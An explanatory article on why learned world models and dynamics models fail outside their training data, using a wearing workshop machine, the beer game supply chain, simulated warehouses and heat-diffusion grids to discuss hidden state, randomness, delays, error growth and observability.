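# How Learned World Models Behave Outside Their Training Data, and Why Hidden State, Chance and Delay Defeat Them

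## Learned dynamics models and unfamiliar regimes

A learned dynamics model predicts what a system will do next from what it has done so far and the actions that people or machines take on it. Its makers fit it to recordings, such as a robot arm's movements, a hospital's admissions, or a warehouse's orders and deliveries, rather than deriving it entirely from theory. Many researchers now call such a model a world model, but the survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of the term. People even apply it to video generators that take no actions as input. The narrow sense, a model that predicts the next state or observation, is useful because anyone can check a prediction against what happened.

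Learned dynamics models often predict well while the system behaves much as it did in the training data. Outside those conditions they can fail badly, and the failures tend to be worst when part of the system is hidden, events are random, or effects are delayed.

Planning agents depend on learned dynamics models because they try out actions inside the model before taking them. Developers also depend on these models when they test a robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in a learned simulator. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real-world results, but *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states. Some AI safety proposals also need a world model. ARIA (2024), a British research funding agency, backed a "gatekeeper" AI that would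 combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to keep other AI agents within agreed limits.

### A machine that wears out

Suppose a workshop machine is either sound or worn, and the operator cannot tell which by looking at it. Each hour, the operator either runs the machine or overhauls it. A sound machine becomes worn with probability 0.1 during each hour of running, and a worn machine stays worn until an overhaul makes it sound again. At the end of each hour of running, the machine stamps one part, which is faulty with probability 0.05 if the machine is sound and 0.5 if it is worn.

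The machine's condition is its state, which includes everything about it now that affects its future. The stamped part is the observation, running or overhauling the machine is the action, and the change in condition from one hour to the next is a random transition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the general scheme, in which the next state depends on the present state and the action, while the observation depends only on the state. The workshop is partially observable because a good part from a sound machine looks exactly like a good part from a worn one, even though the two machines have different futures.

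The best anyone can do is keep a belief state, a probability for each possible state given everything observed and done so far. Zhu describes two alternating steps, prediction and update. For a freshly overhauled machine, the belief in "worn" starts at zero. The prediction step applies the transition, which raises the belief to 0.1 after an hour's running. The update step then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would produce the observation. A worn machine makes a faulty part with probability 0.5, compared with 0.05 for a sound machine. If the part is faulty, "worn" gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and "sound" gets 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the belief in "worn" rises to 0.05/0.095, about 53%. A good part would have lowered it to about 5.5%.

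A learned model starts without these probabilities and must work from the history of actions and observed parts of the state, or from a summary of that history. Ross, Drygala and colleagues (2025) prove in *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* that a long enough history can stand in for the state in systems that control theorists call observable. When there are delays, the history must also cover actions that have not yet taken effect. Goods that a shop ordered last week but has not received are part of its state today, although they are not on the shelf. Ignoring them contributes to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain.

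The model forecasts thirty hours ahead with a rollout. It predicts the first part, adds that prediction to the history as if it were an observation, predicts the second part from the updated history, and so on.

### How the models are built

The families differ mostly in how much their designers fix before seeing any data. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the past as a list of numbers and updates it with each new observation. A transformer uses a stretch of the history directly, weighting earlier entries by their relevance to the next one. In a neural ODE, a network gives the rate of change of the state and a numerical solver integrates it. Latent world models compress each observation, often a video frame, into a short vector and predict the next vector instead of the next observation. This compression can discard the information that makes a prediction useful. In Zhu's extreme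 example, an encoder turns every history into the same constant, which makes the next vector perfectly predictable but useless.

Other methods look for formulas. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) fits rates of change as a sum of a few terms from a library that the modeller chooses. Genetic programming repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas, keeping the ones that fit best.

A hybrid model takes some equations from known structure and learns the rest. A simulator written as code takes this approach furthest. In *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), a large language model writes the simulator's modules and the links between them, and a separate procedure then calibrates the numbers (rates, coefficients, thresholds) against data. Code can also enforce hard limits. A program that checks capacity will not put thirty patients in twenty beds, whereas a network has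 to learn that limit from examples.

### Six ways to leave the data

The support of a data set is the states, actions and combinations of them that it covers. Conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they never or almost never appear in the data, and a stress test deliberately puts a model in such conditions. There are at least six ways to do this for the workshop.

| What is new | In the workshop |
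|---|---|
| States | A second bearing wears out, which never happened in the records |
| Combinations of familiar states and actions | Operators used to overhaul after every faulty part; now one keeps running |
| Inputs or policies | The machine runs at double speed, or overhauls follow a timetable |
| Parameter values | Cheaper steel raises the hourly chance of wear from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Rules | A new cut-out stops the machine after two faulty parts in a row |
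| Sensors | A stricter inspector rejects parts that used to pass |

New combinations are easy to overlook. A record can contain many hot days and many dry days but no hot, dry days, and checking each variable's range separately would not reveal the gap.

New states, combinations and policies don't change how the machine works. The existing recordings just don't cover them, and recordings from the missing region would help. New parameters, rules or sensors change the process that generates the data, so the old recordings become misleading. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word "shift" for a change in one of the mechanisms behind the data (starting states, observation, execution of the policy, transitions, reward) and treat poor coverage as a different problem. They argue that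 anyone who claims robustness should name the change they tested. None of the studies selected for their review tested a changed observation mechanism.

A changed sensor can also hide other changes. In an example by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera shows the side correctly. Later the agent starts only 30% of its runs on the left, but the camera image is mirrored, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. The starting positions and the camera have both changed, but the observations look the same, at least until the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

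*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) tabulates older terms from statistics. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the relation between input and output, while concept shift changes that relation. Hidden state makes the two hard to tell apart. Suppose a model receives only the last part as input. In a workshop that overhauls its machine constantly, a good part nearly always comes before another good one. In a workshop that never overhauls, the machine ends up worn, and a faulty part follows a good one half the time. A model trained in the first workshop has learned a relation that is wrong in the second, even though the same rules govern the machine and only the operator's habits differ.

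### What a perfect fit leaves open

Suppose the data cover values of x from 0 to 1, and the true rule is that the output equals x. Now consider the rule

output = x + c · max(0, x − 1)²

for any number c. Between 0 and 1 the extra term vanishes, so every choice of c fits the data perfectly. At x = 3 the prediction is 3 + 4c, which is 3 if c is 0 and 43 if c is 10. No amount of data from between 0 and 1 can choose among these rules. Something else has to, whether the form of the model, its starting weights or the way training adjusts them.

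Some dynamical systems have several attractors, which are the long-run patterns that trajectories settle into. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove that if the training data come from only some basins, then under mild conditions infinitely many smooth systems match the true system exactly in those basins but differ from it in the others by at least a fixed amount. This holds for any loss function used in training.

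Göring and colleagues trained three leading kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, a standard system with two basins. The models reproduced that basin and failed on the other. More data from the same basin did not help, but the same architectures learned the whole system when trained on data from both. The researchers then took networks that already modeled both basins correctly and trained them further on only one. Error in that basin hardly changed, while error in the other rose about twentyfold. The networks could therefore represent both basins, but further training on one moved them away from that solution.

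In the same study, SINDy did much better when its library contained the right terms. A single trajectory is then enough to recover the whole system, except for some special trajectories that leave the equation ambiguous. When the library lacked the cubic term that the Duffing equation needs, the recovered system was at best locally correct.

In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) trained ten networks from different random starts on the same noiseless data. Their predictions agreed inside the training region and tended to scatter outside it, however wide the region was. Rowan argues that, in general, a model extrapolates only if its mathematical form can match the true process and the data determine its parameters. A straight line fitted to points from a parabola meets only the second condition, because it has one best slope and intercept but the wrong form. Rowan also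 rules out neural differential equations, on the grounds that the equations of physics are simple and deep networks are not. That seems too strong. Rowan concedes that there is no definitive proof, and the networks of Göring and colleagues could represent both basins, though nothing in the data from one basin led them to do so. There may also be no short equation to match for a hospital or a warehouse.

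### Predicting the average

A model trained with the wrong objective can also fail within the range of its training data. Suppose the next value is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A model that always predicts 5 is off by 5 every time, so its squared error is 25. No other constant prediction has a lower expected squared error, because that error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance from the prediction to the mean, and only the second term depends on the prediction. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives the general proof.

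A model that has learned the system exactly draws 0 or 10 with equal probability. Half of its draws are right and half are off by 10, so its squared error averages 50. A model that always predicts 5, a value that never occurs, has a squared error of 25, so squared error ranks it above the correct model. The Wasserstein distance reverses the order. It is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, which is 5 for the constant guess, since all of its probability must move from 5 to 0 or 10, and 0 for the correct model.

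If a ward is equally likely to receive no patients or ten each night, a forecast of five is fine for estimating the long-run average, but anyone using it to staff the ward will find it wrong every night. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes the same problem in robot navigation, where the midpoint between a left-hand and a right-hand route may not be on either route.

Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*. Two shapes move in a box, and each time a shape hits a wall, it is equally likely to bounce normally or go back the way it came. The models receive 16 frames and predict the next 16. Because the rules are known, the researchers could list every possible future and score both how close the predictions came to a possible future and how many of the futures they covered. The combined error was 17.1 for a network that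 gave one prediction and 4.31 for their model, which samples futures. The gap was much the same on closeness alone, 15.7 against 4.35, so it was not just a result of one prediction being unable to cover many futures. An earlier sampling model had a combined error of 14.4, so being able to sample does not guarantee good samples.

Choosing the likeliest value instead of the average causes a different problem in rollouts, even if the model has every probability exactly right. In the workshop example, even a worn machine makes good parts half the time, so a faulty part is never the likelier outcome. A rollout that feeds back the likeliest part therefore adds "good" to the history every hour. An unbroken run of good parts is evidence of a sound machine, so the belief in "worn" settles near 12%. In reality, the probability that a machine is worn after thirty hours without an overhaul is 1 − 0.9³⁰,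 about 96%. Rollouts that draw each part at random, averaged over many runs, give the right answer.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Even in a system without chance or hidden state, small errors can build up. Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step. Let L measure how far the true system can stretch differences, so that two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later. After k steps the rollout is off by some amount E(k). At the next step the system stretches the old error to at most L·E(k), and the model adds a fresh error of at most e:

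E(k + 1) ≤ e + L·E(k)

Starting from no error, the total after H steps is at most e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)), which sums to

E(H) ≤ e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply He when L = 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of bound to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. Take e = 0.01, L = 1.1 and H = 30. Since 1.1³⁰ is about 17.4, the bound is 0.01 × 16.4/0.1, or about 1.6, which is more than 160 times the one-step error. With L = 1 it would be 0.3. With L = 0.9 it could never pass 0.1, however long the rollout, because the system shrinks old errors faster than new ones arrive. Values above 1 are normal for chaotic systems and for robots that touch things, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), which proposes predicting the distant state in a single jump. That avoids the feedback, but it pays only if the error of the jump grows more slowly with distance than the bound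 does.

The formula gives an upper bound, and many rollouts stay well below it. A more serious problem is that the proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) requires the one-step error to stay below e at every state and action the rollouts visit, while developers usually measure e on held-out recordings, which come from the support. Once a rollout leaves the support, the real one-step error can be much larger than the measured one, so the guarantee no longer holds just when it would be useful. Planning makes this worse, since an agent that searches for the best predicted outcome may find places where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

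Discrete events break the other assumption. Suppose a cut-out stops the machine at 80 degrees. The machine runs at 79.9 degrees and stops at 80.1, and the outcomes differ just as much between 79.999 and 80.001. No finite L bounds such a jump, so an arbitrarily small error in the predicted temperature can put the rollout on a different course.

### Randomness and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the system is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the forecaster does not know how it works (epistemic uncertainty). In the workshop, uncertainty about whether wear will occur in a given hour is aleatoric, while not knowing whether the hourly chance is 0.05 or 0.15 is epistemic. More records narrow the estimate of that chance, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts this as reducing epistemic uncertainty, since each event is still random.

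Randomness at a known rate and uncertainty about the rate can produce the same one-step forecast. If a sound machine is known to wear at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the probability that it wears in the next hour is 0.1. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the probability is also 0.1. Over thirty hours, the forecasts differ. With the known rate, the machine stays sound with probability 0.9³⁰, about 4%. With the unknown rate, the probability is the average of 0.95³⁰ and 0.85³⁰, about 11%, because the true rate is the same in every hour. A model that treats uncertainty about the rate as part of each step's randomness will predict the first hour correctly but understate the chance of thirty hours without wear by more than half.

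The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the modeller measures. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as random even though someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. This matters a great deal when state is hidden. If the machine wore out after exactly ten hours of running, a model without access to the hour count would treat the wear as random and learn a rate for it. More records of the same kind would only make its estimate of that rate more precise, but adding readings from an hour meter would remove the randomness.

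Uncertainty about a simulator's structure is harder to quantify than uncertainty about its numerical parameters. Holt and colleagues can compute a full probability distribution over their simulator's parameters, but they caution that it assumes the structure is correct. If the code leaves out a module that the real system has, the distribution may be narrow but centred on the wrong values.

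## A supply chain with delays

The beer game is a classroom exercise in managing a supply chain. Jay Forrester developed it at MIT, and teachers have used it since the 1950s to show how delays turn a small change in demand into large swings in orders and stock. The rules are simple and customer demand is almost constant, so nearly everything that goes wrong comes from the delays and how people handle them. Anyone who fits a model to such a chain faces the same difficulty as the players, because next week's stock depends on goods already on their way.

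### Four players and one change in demand

The players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive a delivery, ship what the next player down the chain has ordered, and place an order with the next player up. Orders and shipments both take time to travel, and unfilled orders remain as backlog. In *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (Paine, 2021), everyone starts with 12 cases in stock and 4 in transit at each step of the shipping route. Holding a case costs $0.50 a week and owing one costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer knows what customers buy.

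Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. If goods take three weeks to arrive, a steady flow of 8 a week needs 24 cases in transit instead of 12, so each player has to order a one-time total of 12 more cases than they sell. After that, everyone could order 8 a week for the rest of the game.

People don't settle down like that. Within a few weeks their stocks and backlogs begin to swing, and the swings grow over time and along the chain. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, an experiment that reached a journal in 1989, described the players' habits with a formula:

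order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on the way)

The order can't go below zero. Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the weight they give to goods already ordered. A player who counts all of those goods has a β of 1. According to Paine, an α of 0.26 and a β of 0.34 best fit all of Sterman's teams together, so the players behaved as if only about a third of the goods on the way existed. Later behavioral studies, including *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2003), examined the swings in chains with random demand.

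Suppose a player with a low β is 10 cases short and, on top of normal orders, orders the whole gap they perceive. In the first week they order 10. In the second week nothing has arrived, and they count the 10 on the way as 3.4, so they order another 6.6. In the third week they order 4.4 more. By then 21 extra cases are on the way to fill a gap of 10. With a β of 1, the player would have ordered 10 cases once and waited.

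Paine simulated a team with the fitted human values for 52 weeks, and its cost was $9,978. Changing only the retailer's values to the ones that minimized the team's cost cut it to $1,440, with a β of 0.975. Changing only the factory's values cut the cost by about half, but the best β there was only 0.05, so remembering the pipeline isn't the right correction in every position.

AI agents based on language models have also been erratic at the game. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put them in the retailer's position for 25 weeks, while fixed rules ran the other three positions, and compared nine ways of organizing an agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, a discussion among several agents had the lowest cost, about 19,400, and the most expensive method cost 56,100. With GPT-4.1, the discussion had the highest cost of the nine, at 54,700. Both models are now old,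 so the costs are a poor guide to current ones, but the reversal is a reason not to read much into one good score.

### Goods in transit as hidden state

Two weeks can look the same in a shop's records, each with 12 cases in stock at the start and demand for 4. In one, a delivery of 4 is due, so the week ends with 12 + 4 − 4 = 12 cases. In the other, a delivery of 20 is due, so it ends with 28. If both kinds of week are equally common, a model trained on squared error that receives only stock and demand will predict the average, 20, which never occurs.

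A model that gives probabilities could predict 12 or 28 with equal chance, the best possible forecast from those two numbers. A column of past orders, like the hour meter in the workshop, would remove the randomness if deliveries always take the same time. With a lead time of two weeks, this week's delivery is whatever the shop ordered two weeks ago, so a model that receives the last four weeks of orders can find the 4 or the 20 among them and predict the right stock.

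The repair fails if the lead time grows to six weeks, because the order about to arrive is no longer in the four-week window. A longer window is necessary but may not be enough. A model with an eight-week window that was trained on a two-week lead time has learned to copy the order from two weeks back, and nothing in its data would have taught it to use the order from six weeks back instead.

Suppose a shop sells and orders 4 cases a week and has 12 in stock when the lead time for new orders rises from two weeks to six. The last of the old orders arrive on time. Four weeks then pass without a delivery, and the stock falls from 12 to 8, 4, 0 and then a backlog of 4. A rollout from the trained model predicts a stock of 12 every week. The model is given the shop's whole recent history, and its arithmetic is correct for the world in its training data.

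Real lead times also vary from order to order. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* that even in the beer game, where transport takes a fixed time, the wait is random because suppliers run out of stock. Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017) show records in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* from a maker of measuring equipment whose production batches often overtook one another. In such a chain, a complete list of past orders doesn't determine what arrives next week. The forecaster also needs the due dates, or a belief state over them.

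Paine gave a reinforcement-learning agent a window of past observations that matched the delay in the game. Playing with simulated human-like teammates, the agent cut the average cost by 34% to 46% in the three positions nearest the customer but raised it by 30% at the factory. Paine then added random noise to the teammates' orders, so that they behaved differently than in training. As wholesaler, the agent still saved 26% when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 cases. A version of Sterman's formula with optimized parameters saved 25% in the same position without noise, but raised costs by 36% at that noise level. Paine did not vary the delay, so these results don't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar one.

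### How a longer delay changes the orders

A changed lead time also changes how much orders vary, even if everyone follows the same rule and customers behave as before. *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) puts a lower bound on the effect, and the same researchers derive it in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*.

Their retailer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. She aims to have enough goods in stock and on order to cover L weeks at that rate. Each week she orders what customers have just bought, plus any change in her target. When a new week enters the average and an old one drops out, the average changes by the difference between the two divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much:

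order = newest demand + (L/p) × (newest demand − demand p weeks earlier)

With p = 5 and L = 2, if customers buy 10 extra cases one week, she orders 14 extra. Five weeks later, when that week drops out of the average, she orders 4 fewer than usual. With L = 6, she orders 22 extra and later 12 fewer.

If demand is independent from week to week, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Multiplying this out gives the bound:

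order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The bound is an equality when the retailer keeps no safety stock. A safety stock that she adjusts to her recent forecast errors can only add to the variance.

An order placed at the end of week t arrives at the start of week t + L, so L = 2 means that one full week passes in between. The chapter describes L as the lead time plus 1. For p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12 when L = 2 and 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 = 6.28 when L = 6, so waiting four more weeks roughly triples the variance.

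Suppose weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 cases and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of orders is then 14.6 cases when L = 2 and 25.1 when L = 6. If a model is trained on data from the shorter delay, about 95% of the weekly orders in that data are between 71 and 129 cases. Under the longer delay, about a quarter of weekly orders fall outside that range. Checking only whether customer demand still looks like the training data won't reveal the problem, because demand hasn't changed.

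The effect compounds upstream. If each stage has information only about the orders it receives, the bound for the chain is the product of the bounds for its stages, according to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Logistics and Supply Chain Management* (2009). The bound is 4.5 for two stages with L = 2 and 39 for two stages with L = 6.

Uncertain lead times can matter even more than long ones. Michna and colleagues extend the formula to a retailer who estimates the lead time from past deliveries. Suppose L is 1 or 3 with equal chance, so it still averages 2, and the retailer averages five past lead times. In the example with a mean demand of 100, their formula then gives a ratio of about 10.1 instead of 2.12. The ratio is higher because one delivery can change the estimated lead time by 0.4 weeks, which changes the target by 40 cases, four times the standard deviation of demand.

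All of this depends on the ordering rule. Chen and colleagues note that a retailer who never changes her target passes customer demand on unaltered, so there is no bullwhip effect. Their model also lets her return excess stock for free, which is hard to believe when the swings are large enough to make orders negative. The bound is also lower if demand is positively correlated from week to week. So the numbers don't carry over to a real warehouse, but the reason a longer delay takes a model outside its training range applies wherever people base stock targets on recent demand.

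### Does it help to know the equations?

Since the balance of goods in and goods out holds in any warehouse, it seems sensible to build it into the model. Naik, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *BULL-ODE*, tested this idea on a simulated shop with stock I, order rate O and demand D. Two equations generated the data:

dI/dt = O − D

dO/dt = (1/τ) × [D + α(target − I) − O]

Stock rises with orders and falls with demand. The order rate moves toward current demand plus a correction for any gap between the stock and its target. The researchers set τ, which controls how slowly orders adjust, to 5, and α, the strength of the correction, to 0.8. The target stock was 100 and typical demand was 10.

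The experiments used three kinds of random demand. In the first, called AR(1), 60% of each departure from the average carries over to the next step, plus a new random shock with a standard deviation of 3. In the second, demand at each step is an independent Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 5. The third is lognormal, a heavy-tailed distribution that occasionally produces very large values.

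One model was a neural ODE, with two hidden layers of 64 units, that had to learn the rates of change of all three quantities. The other, a hybrid, kept the first equation unchanged and added a small network to the second to learn whatever the formula for orders might have missed. Both models trained on the first part of a run of 30 time units and then forecast the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for the two milder kinds of demand.

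| Demand and forecast quantity | Neural ODE, 90% training | Hybrid, 90% training | Neural ODE, 60% training | Hybrid, 60% training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), stock | 4.92 | 0.26 | 11.25 | 5.09 |
| AR(1), orders | 6.48 | 2.11 | 4.45 | 6.72 |
| AR(1), demand | 5.38 | 2.32 | 4.09 | 1.59 |
| Gaussian, stock | 5.96 | 0.95 | 2.43 | 3.77 |
| Gaussian, orders | 7.45 | 4.08 | 10.58 | 5.29 |
| Gaussian, demand | 3.61 | 3.10 | 8.38 | 2.16 |

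With lognormal demand, the result reversed. After training on 90% of the run, the neural ODE's error in forecasting orders was 1.42, compared with 8.04 for the hybrid. Naik and colleagues conclude that modelers should enforce known structure when noise is modest and relax it when extreme events dominate.

The experiment doesn't support advice that general, because the hybrid started with the same equations that produced the data. If its small network had output zero, the hybrid would have been an exact model of stock and orders, so the network had nothing to learn. The hybrid's good results with mild noise mostly confirm that it helps to start with the correct equations.

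This also makes the hybrid's failure under heavy-tailed demand harder to explain than the paper acknowledges. Naik and colleagues attribute the failure to the hybrid's structure, which they think reacts too weakly to rare spikes. But the same structure generated the spikes in orders that the hybrid was supposed to forecast. A more likely cause is that the hybrid takes demand as an input and assumes its expected path is known, so a burst missing from that path can't affect the forecast orders. Poor training of the extra network is another possibility.

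The results in the milder cases are also more mixed than in the paper's summary. With 60% of the run used for training, the neural ODE was better on orders under AR(1) demand and on stock under Gaussian demand. Changing the training fraction also changed the forecast length, from 12 time units with 60% to 3 with 90%. With these settings the shop's stock and orders oscillate with a period of about 16 time units, so the 90% test covers less than a fifth of one cycle, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the dynamics.

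Some of the scores look odd. No forecaster can expect an error below 5 on independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, yet the hybrid's demand error in the Gaussian case was 2.16 over 12 time units. Perhaps the simulated demand was smoother than the description suggests, or the hybrid had information about it that a forecaster wouldn't have. In the same case, the neural ODE's stock error fell from 5.96 to 2.43 with less data and a longer forecast. The table gives one number for each case and no spread over repeated runs, so chance may explain much of this.

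More importantly, the test period was just a later part of the same run, so the study offers little evidence about unfamiliar regimes. Nothing in the shop was hidden from the models, and an order raised the stock immediately. Naik and colleagues list the lack of delays and the fully observed demand among the study's limits.

A transport delay would have caused problems for both models. If goods take d time units to arrive, the correct balance is dI/dt = O(t − d) − D. A hybrid with the original first equation would add goods to the stock as soon as they were ordered. Training could not correct that equation, because the network is in the other one. The neural ODE would also lack the information it needs, because it computes the rates of change only from the present values of I, O and D, which don't include goods in transit. Either model would need past orders or the goods in transit as an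 additional input. Building an equation into a model is a real advantage when the modeler knows it to be true, but the original equation is false for a warehouse with delays.

### A simulator that records the pipeline

*ISOMORPH* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) models a much larger supply chain and records the goods in transit as part of the state. The chain links 13 US cities: three sources, nine warehouses and a final destination in New York. The main data set follows 50 products in daily steps for 20 years. A warehouse reorders when its stock of a product falls below a threshold. At the sources, the lead time is random, with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean.

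The state holds the stock and backlog at each location, the outstanding orders with their quantities and due dates, the shipments on their way to New York, and a running estimate of demand. For 50 products, this takes at least 2,000 numbers. Zhang and colleagues explain that without the orders, the shipments and the demand estimate, the next day's stock would also depend on earlier days. Including them makes the present state enough to give the probabilities for the next day, provided that the underlying demand rates, which rise and fall with seasons, bursts and shocks, are treated as a known schedule. A forecaster who doesn't have the schedule must also infer these hidden rates.

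The simulated chain shows a moderate bullwhip effect. Averaged over 29 runs with different settings, the variance of monthly inflow divided by that of monthly outflow was 1.93 in New York and 1.07 at the Nashville hub. In measurements from real industries, the median ratio was 0.97 and the 90th percentile was 1.90, so about half of those industries had no amplification. Monthly figures hide some of the amplification. With daily figures, the simulated ratio in New York was 22.64, because shipments arrive in bursts that even out over a month.

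Zhang and colleagues removed the link from Nashville to Atlanta, which has no alternative, for 60 days. Flows dropped first near the cut and later farther along, as goods already on the road arrived and warehouses used up their stock. New York's stock had not returned to its earlier level by the end of the 130-day window. A model that receives only New York's figures would have had ordinary inputs in the first days after the cut, even though a shortage was coming.

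The study's forecasting experiment came close to that situation. Six forecasters each received 512 days of history for the series they were to predict. They then forecast up to 30 days ahead. The history didn't include the orders and shipments that the simulator records. Three were large pretrained models that had not been trained on this chain (Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM). The other three (ARIMA, ETS and PatchTST) were fitted to each run separately.

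The main score is a forecaster's average error divided by the average error of repeating the value from a week earlier, measured over the preceding 512 days. For customer demand, which the network doesn't influence, all six forecasters scored between 0.83 and 0.90. They did about as well on the share of each route's capacity in use. Moirai had the best scores for the backlog in New York, at 2.23, and for the share of demand served from stock, at 1.47. PatchTST scored 4.84 and 7.71 on these two, despite training on the same chain, and ARIMA's errors were in the millions.

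The evidence that hidden goods in transit caused the poor scores is weaker than the main table suggests. In that table, the quantities that depend on the pipeline appear hardest to forecast, but a second score, which the researchers computed only for the pretrained models, reverses the order. It measures the error of the whole forecast distribution relative to the size of the quantity. By this measure, backlog was the easiest of the four targets, with scores of at most 0.007, while demand had scores from 0.046 to 0.118. The order differs because the main table divides each model's error by the error of repeating an old value. Backlog usually changes slowly compared with its size, so that error is small, and dividing by it makes any mistake look large.

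The forecasters' uncertainty ranges are more worrying. Chronos's ranges should have contained the true backlog 80% of the time but did so only 7% to 12% of the time. For TimesFM, the same kind of range contained it 91% of the time one day ahead, 30% at seven days and 91% at thirty. Many of the misses may have been narrow, given how small the distribution errors were, but a manager could not use such ranges to decide when to worry. Moirai's ranges were too wide and contained the true backlog at least 93% of the time.

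Some of the 29 simulator runs vary the source lead time. But ARIMA, ETS and PatchTST were trained from scratch on every run, so none of them had to forecast under a lead time that differed from the one in its training data. Holt and colleagues include a lead-time test in their work on G-Sim, discussed in the section on epidemics, stock and hospital beds.

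## What incomplete observations leave out

The forecasters in the simulated supply chain weren't given the list of orders on the way, and many of them did badly, but that alone doesn't establish why. A model with incomplete observations can fail because the observations lack information it needs, which calls for another sensor. It can also fail because it didn't extract information that was there, which calls for a better model. Experiments on simple physical systems help to distinguish these causes, because the researchers know the true equations and can compare what a model has learned with the real state.

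### When readings determine the state

Suppose two identical metal blocks touch each other, at temperatures u and w. Each minute, each block moves a tenth of the way toward the other's temperature:

next u = 0.9u + 0.1w

next w = 0.1u + 0.9w

Suppose a sensor reports only the average temperature of the two blocks. It will read 20 degrees forever whether both blocks start at 20 or one starts at 0 and the other at 40, because the heat that one block loses goes into the other. No recording, however long, can distinguish the two cases. If the sensor is on the first block instead, two readings are enough. Readings of 0 and then 4 mean that 0.1w = 4, where w is the second block's starting temperature, so the second block started at 40.

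Control theorists call two states indistinguishable if they produce the same readings at every sampled time. A system is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. For linear systems, the observability matrix gives a test. Write the state as a column of n numbers, let A be the matrix that advances it by one step, and let h be the row of weights that turns it into a reading. The rows of the observability matrix are then

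h, hA, hA², …, hAⁿ⁻¹

The first reading is h times the starting state, the second is hA times the starting state, and so on. The system is observable exactly when n of the rows h, hA, and so on are linearly independent, since the readings then give n separate equations for n unknowns. With the sensor on the first block, the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are independent. If the sensor reads the average instead, both rows are (0.5, 0.5), so the second reading repeats the first.

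An equivalent test uses the eigenvectors of A, the patterns that change only in size, if at all, from one step to the next. The system is observable if the sensor gives a nonzero reading for each one. The blocks have two such patterns. In (1, 1), both blocks are equally warm and nothing changes. In (1, −1), one is as far above the average as the other is below it, and the gap shrinks by a fifth each minute. The sensor reads zero for the second pattern because its average is zero.

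Breaking the symmetry fixes the problem. If the second block is twice as heavy, its temperature moves only half as far, so blocks that start at 0 and 40 degrees reach 4 and 38 after a minute, and their average rises to 21. If the second block is only 1% heavier, the average after a minute is 20.02, and it never rises above 20.1. That system passes both tests, but a thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree would always read 20. Ross and colleagues list this as an open problem, because observability is a yes-or-no condition and a system can satisfy it and still be very hard to learn.

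### Heat and waves through coarse averages

Their experiments scale the blocks up to grids of points on which heat spreads or waves travel. One model receives averages over square patches of 16 points and predicts the next set of averages. A second model then rebuilds the full grid from several sets of averages.

Ross and colleagues explain why a history of averages can replace the state. If the system is observable, a long enough history determines the whole grid. The equations carry that grid forward one step, and averaging the new grid gives the next observation. Combining these steps gives a single function from the history to the next observation, which a model can learn without working out the grid. Each set of averages has a sixteenth as many numbers as the grid, so it takes at least 16 sets to match the number of unknowns. For waves it takes 32, because the state also includes how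 fast each point is moving.

The heat and wave equations are not observable through these averages when the conductivity or wave speed is the same everywhere. Their eigenvectors are then regular ripples. If a ripple repeats every four points, a patch four points wide contains one full cycle, which averages to zero. Ross and colleagues restored observability by varying the conductivity or wave speed randomly from point to point, which distorts the ripples so that they no longer average to zero.

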